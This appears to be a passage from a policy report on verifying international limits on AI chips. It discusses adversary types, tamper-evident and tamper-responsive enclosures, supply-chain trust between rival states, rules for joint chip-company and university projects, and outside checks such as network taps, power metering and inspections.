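Meanwhile, the students could write the circuit they originally wanted and test it on a reprogrammable chip. This may not take long, since *Design Conductor 2.0* describes an AI agent that designed a processor for running language models in 80 hours, tested it and adapted it for a reprogrammable chip. The students could then spend most of their time attacking the counter. By the end of 2028, they could offer Nvidia or AMD a published circuit, a set of tests and a list of the attacks it had withstood, in time for the architecture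 of a chip due to ship in about 2031.

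## Security constraints on joint work

Before a chip company and outside researchers design a feature together, they need to agree on which attackers it must withstand. A counter that withstands a year of attacks by students might fail within a month in a government laboratory. The partners also need rules for the secrets they will share, because one leaked signing key could compromise the feature on every chip at once.

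### Three kinds of adversary

CNAS uses "adversary" for anyone who tries to get around a mechanism, which can include an otherwise respectable company. It sorts adversaries into three classes by their willingness to cheat, not their skill. Minimal adversaries don't try to cheat, covert ones cheat only if they think they won't be caught, and overt ones cheat openly.

A covert adversary is a government that breaks a treaty but wants to keep it in force. Petrie and Aarne think such a government might assign hundreds of specialists to the job. A government that had abandoned the treaty might assign thousands.

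Researchers disagree about what kind of adversary companies are. Longview Philanthropy counts typical private companies as minimal adversaries. Petrie and Aarne treat AI developers under domestic regulation as covert adversaries, citing Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped cars pass emissions tests they should have failed. Both views can be right, since a company may willingly report where its chips are and still be tempted to hide a forbidden training run.

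No public test has set these mechanisms against a state, so the table gives judgements, not results.

| Adversary | What should hold | What probably won't |
|---|---|---|
| A firm that isn't trying to cheat | Attestation and location software on today's chips | Very little, if the firm also keeps thieves out |
| A covert cheat | Enclosures that show tampering, combined with random inspections | Firmware checks alone, since a software attack may leave no mark |
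| A state that cheats openly | Limits on how many chips it can get; for a time, perhaps, an enclosure that disables the chip | Anything that relies on inspections or reports, which the state can refuse |

There is some evidence for the top row. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has used confidential computing to run safety tests on a model in private, in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. All the participants wanted the pilot to work.

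For treaties, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends making tampering detectable, as nuclear inspectors do, rather than trying to build a chip that nobody can break. This is sensible against an adversary who wants to hide the tampering, but not against one willing to do it openly.

### Why possession is the hard case

A data centre can disconnect an intruder who attacks over the internet, but a chip's owner can take the chip apart in private, work on it for months and practise on spares. If the owner finds a flaw in the circuits, the manufacturer usually can't repair the chips it has already sold. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

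Most security engineering assumes that the hardware's owner is on the defender's side. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), for example, calls for AI chips that protect a model even when someone physically attacks the hardware. But it also has the owner put those chips in shielded racks, behind double doors that stop anyone from following an employee inside. Those doors don't help an inspector who is checking on the owner.

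Researchers have published attacks that defeat the protected areas on some commercial chips. These protections can still be useful, because the damage depends on how far an attack spreads. Extracting keys one chip at a time is slow, but a flaw in shared firmware could let an attacker disable the protections on thousands of chips in an afternoon. A joint project should therefore make sure that breaking one chip doesn't help an attacker break others.

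### How enclosures work

A tamper-evident enclosure leaves a mark when someone opens it. It can be as simple as a numbered seal monitored by a camera and needs no battery, but someone has to inspect it in person.

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 sealed chips and the owner has secretly opened 100. Inspectors who examine 300 chips at random have about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one that the owner opened. If they recognise the damage only half the time, the chance of catching the owner falls to about 78 percent. An owner who opened only ten chips would have a good chance of escaping, but ten chips are of little use for training a large model. Petrie and Aarne point out that a cheat could report the opened chips as lost, so inspectors would also have to limit how many can go missing.

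A tamper-responsive enclosure erases the device's secret keys within milliseconds, while the intruder is still getting in. Without the keys, the chip may still be able to compute but can't sign a valid report. The design by Petrie and colleagues can optionally disable the chip as well. The sensors have to work when the power is off, so they normally need a battery.

Another design calculates the key from small electrical irregularities in the wall, which the device measures each time it needs the key. Drilling a hole changes the measurements, so the device can no longer calculate the key. Engineers call this a physically unclonable function. It needs no battery, but the measurement can take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks without other sensors. Losing the key stops the chip only if the chip needs something encrypted with it, such as its firmware. One leaked copy of that firmware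 could defeat the protection on every chip.

O'Gara and colleagues recommend several layers of protection, so that an attacker who gets through one still faces the next. They also suggest regular audits against a version of the US FIPS standard adapted to AI hardware. In April 2025, only four devices, from IBM and Private Machines, held the highest FIPS rating. Nobody had publicly broken these devices, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. All four are small security processors, and it is unknown how well they would withstand an attack by a state.

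Every opening for cooling is a possible way in for an attacker, and the need for repairs is as big a problem. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days and traced 78 percent of the unexpected ones to hardware. Not every fault requires opening a server, but technicians can't leave thousands of chips sealed for years.

If hardware is protected by seals, an inspector can watch a repair and then fit a new seal. If it is in a tamper-responsive enclosure, the owner must either have an approved way to open it, which an attacker might copy, or leave broken chips inside and buy spares. False alarms also cost money. If sensors wrongly disabled one chip in a thousand each year, an owner of 100,000 chips would lose 100 of them, worth $3 million at the price above. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would accept 1 or 2 percent of extra cost in ordinary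 circumstances, 5 percent to meet a regulation, and 20 percent with strong support from senior leadership. Losing 100 chips is well within those limits, but developers would object much more to an alarm that shut down a whole rack in the middle of a training run.

### Trust between rival states

If Nvidia designs a chip and TSMC makes it, the Chinese government has to trust that neither added a function that sends out data or shuts the chip down. If Huawei designs the chip, the US government has to trust that Huawei left no secret way around the checks. Designing the chip together doesn't remove the suspicion, because, as Petrie and Aarne warn, a state could use its place on the design team to introduce a weakness that the other side would struggle to find.

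Making a chip takes hundreds of steps, and someone could insert a malicious circuit at any stage of manufacture, according to ACM Queue (2020). Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* explains that users must also trust everyone in the supply chain not to have kept a copy of a chip's secret key, and the attestation service not to issue false certificates. Even examining every transistor would not reveal whether a key had been copied.

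*Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) proposes publishing chip designs and using imaging to confirm that a finished chip matches its design. Baker and colleagues work out what rival states would have to do. Their study, a RAND working paper, draws on published research and 18 expert interviews but has not been through peer review. The process would go roughly like this:

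1. The designer discloses the relevant parts of the design.
2. Inspectors choose finished chips at random, strip them layer by layer and scan each layer with an electron microscope.
3. They compare the scans with the layout the designer disclosed, and the layout with the circuit design behind it.
4. Experts search the design itself for hidden functions, because a perfect match shows only that the factory followed the plan.
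5. If they find a flaw, the designer fixes it, or the states stop relying on that part of the chip.

A modern chip can have up to 100 layers. To save time, inspectors could strip each of 100 copies down to a different layer, but a single complete scan would then destroy about $3 million worth of H100s. Scanning only the security circuits would be quicker. The paper still lists automatically checking that a scan matches the designer's code as an unsolved problem.

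Chip companies would probably object most to disclosing their designs. Baker and colleagues suggest that disclosure may harm them less than they fear, since thieves have reportedly taken many leading designs already and customers might value a chip that outsiders had examined. The point about theft is weak, because publication would give every rival a design that theft may have given to only one. Companies would more easily accept disclosing only the security circuits, and only to inspectors.

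Building trust in a small separate device is simpler than building it in a whole AI chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest using a reprogrammable chip, whose regular structure is easier to inspect. The states could load a public design onto it after manufacture, so a saboteur at the factory would have trouble knowing which circuits to target. Petrie and Aarne also consider using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and accepting any result that two of them agree on. Unlike the two-processor design, this would stop one faulty processor from locking the device, but two manufacturers working together could still control it.

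### Rules for a joint project

A confidentiality agreement can specify who may read an unreleased design, but the company must also prevent unauthorized changes to it. An interviewee with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people would normally know about a change to an existing chip, because software enforces approvals and several levels of staff must sign off. Outside researchers should go through the same approvals.

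Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some details of a verification system so that experts can test it, and keeping others secret so that a cheat can't prepare for everything. Secret circuits would worry a rival state, so the details to hide are probably the inspection dates and which chips will be examined.

A publication deadline works for a flaw that new firmware can fix, but a permanent flaw in the circuits is harder to handle because no deadline will produce a repair. Publishing the details would help anyone trying to cheat, while silence would leave governments relying on a broken check. The project could immediately tell everyone who depends on the feature that reports from the affected chips are no longer reliable, and withhold details of how to exploit the flaw until inspectors have another check in place. Under a treaty, the project would have to tell the rival government too.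 If only Nvidia and the US government knew, the Chinese government would have good reason to ask what they had done with the information.

Researchers also need a reason to report the flaws they find. In mid-2025 Nvidia had no programme that paid outsiders for finding flaws, and companies that did have one rarely offered more than $100,000, even for the most serious flaws. That is about the price of three H100s, and a smuggler with thousands of chips could pay much more for a flaw.

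Under export controls, a US chip company can keep the key that signs its firmware, because the regulator already trusts the company more than it trusts smugglers. A treaty partner might not trust the company, so Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties could take away its authority to approve firmware and give it to the verifier. Requiring several signatures, as FlexHEG does for changes to its rules, would make it harder for the verifier to abuse that power.

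During development, the university should have only test keys that commercial chips reject, so a theft from its laboratory would not affect any product. Each finished chip should generate its own secret key internally, though Flashbots notes that someone might still extract a key before the chip's protections are in place.

Longview wanted outside testers with experience attacking security hardware, and required them to work closely with the developers. Close contact helps testers find weak points, but it may also make them reluctant to embarrass people they work with, so a second team with no ties to the project would be a useful check. The company should look at how candidates have handled flaws they found in the past, who else pays them, and whether export rules let them see the files. Rival states would each want to send their own experts, because neither would accept the other's vetting.

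Baker and colleagues include intelligence agencies among the possible testers. These agencies have the necessary skills, but one that found a flaw might keep it for its own use. Publishing the design may be a better way to attract independent testers. One interviewee described a hardware security laboratory that does 90 percent of its testing on open-source systems, because they are much easier to study and their developers are more willing to respond.

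### Checking from outside the chip

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, only one of which uses features built into AI chips. Two more use separate devices to monitor either network traffic or physical signs such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. Each layer could in principle verify an agreement alone, but Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical ones until researchers solve many problems.

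A network tap copies a random sample of the data that passes between servers. At 100 gigabytes per second, a tap that kept everything would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Inspectors can rerun parts of the work on computers they trust and check whether the results match what the owner declared. Taps between servers miss the traffic between chips inside the same server, and reaching it would require modifying proprietary hardware such as Nvidia's NVLink. If the chips encrypt their traffic, the owner has to share the keys on a secured computer or turn the encryption off.

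Power meters are easier to install. Training the BLOOM language model drew an average of about 150 kilowatts, but a weather simulation can draw as much. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software using power readings and other measurements identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy. Nobody tried to disguise the work in those tests, and no published study gives the false-alarm rate for power readings alone. Scher and Thiergart expect this kind of classification to be difficult against a state adversary.

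Baker and colleagues would instead have the owner declare all its work and inspectors rerun a sample, then use the readings to check whether the declared work explains all the power the chips used. If the method were accurate to within 5 percent, a data centre with 100,000 chips could hide the work of 5,000. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second each, those chips could perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, six times the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

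Inspectors could start visiting sites immediately, according to Scher and Thiergart. They could count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. They could also check a building's plans during construction, as nuclear inspectors do, to rule out hidden rooms. None of this shows what the chips are computing. Inspections can also miss an undeclared data centre, or training spread over many small ones. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips from the factory rather than search for secret buildings.

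Employees may know about a secret project that the instruments fail to detect. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini lists 1,254, so a secret project of that size would have many potential whistleblowers. But a government could use a smaller group of carefully chosen people, and it would need even fewer if AI systems took over more of the work.

### Are chip companies less necessary?

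Inspections, cameras, power meters and interviews are enough for a treaty that only has to catch large violations, and governments could begin using them without changing any chips. Scher and Thiergart find that physical access can often replace technical features that don't exist yet. Giving inspectors that access requires a political agreement.

More exact checks again require help from chip companies. Tapping the links between individual chips requires the companies' hardware, and tracking chips from the factory requires their manufacturing records. Inspectors also need reliable specifications to work out how much computing a chip should do for a given amount of power, and measuring these independently would be slow and expensive. The most precise sensor-based checks might need a device for every chip, which would mean manufacturing and installing millions of devices.

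Outside checks help least against smuggling, because they work only where a government has declared its data centres and lets inspectors in, and a smuggled chip sits in an undeclared building. The only equipment certain to be there is what the makers built into the chip.
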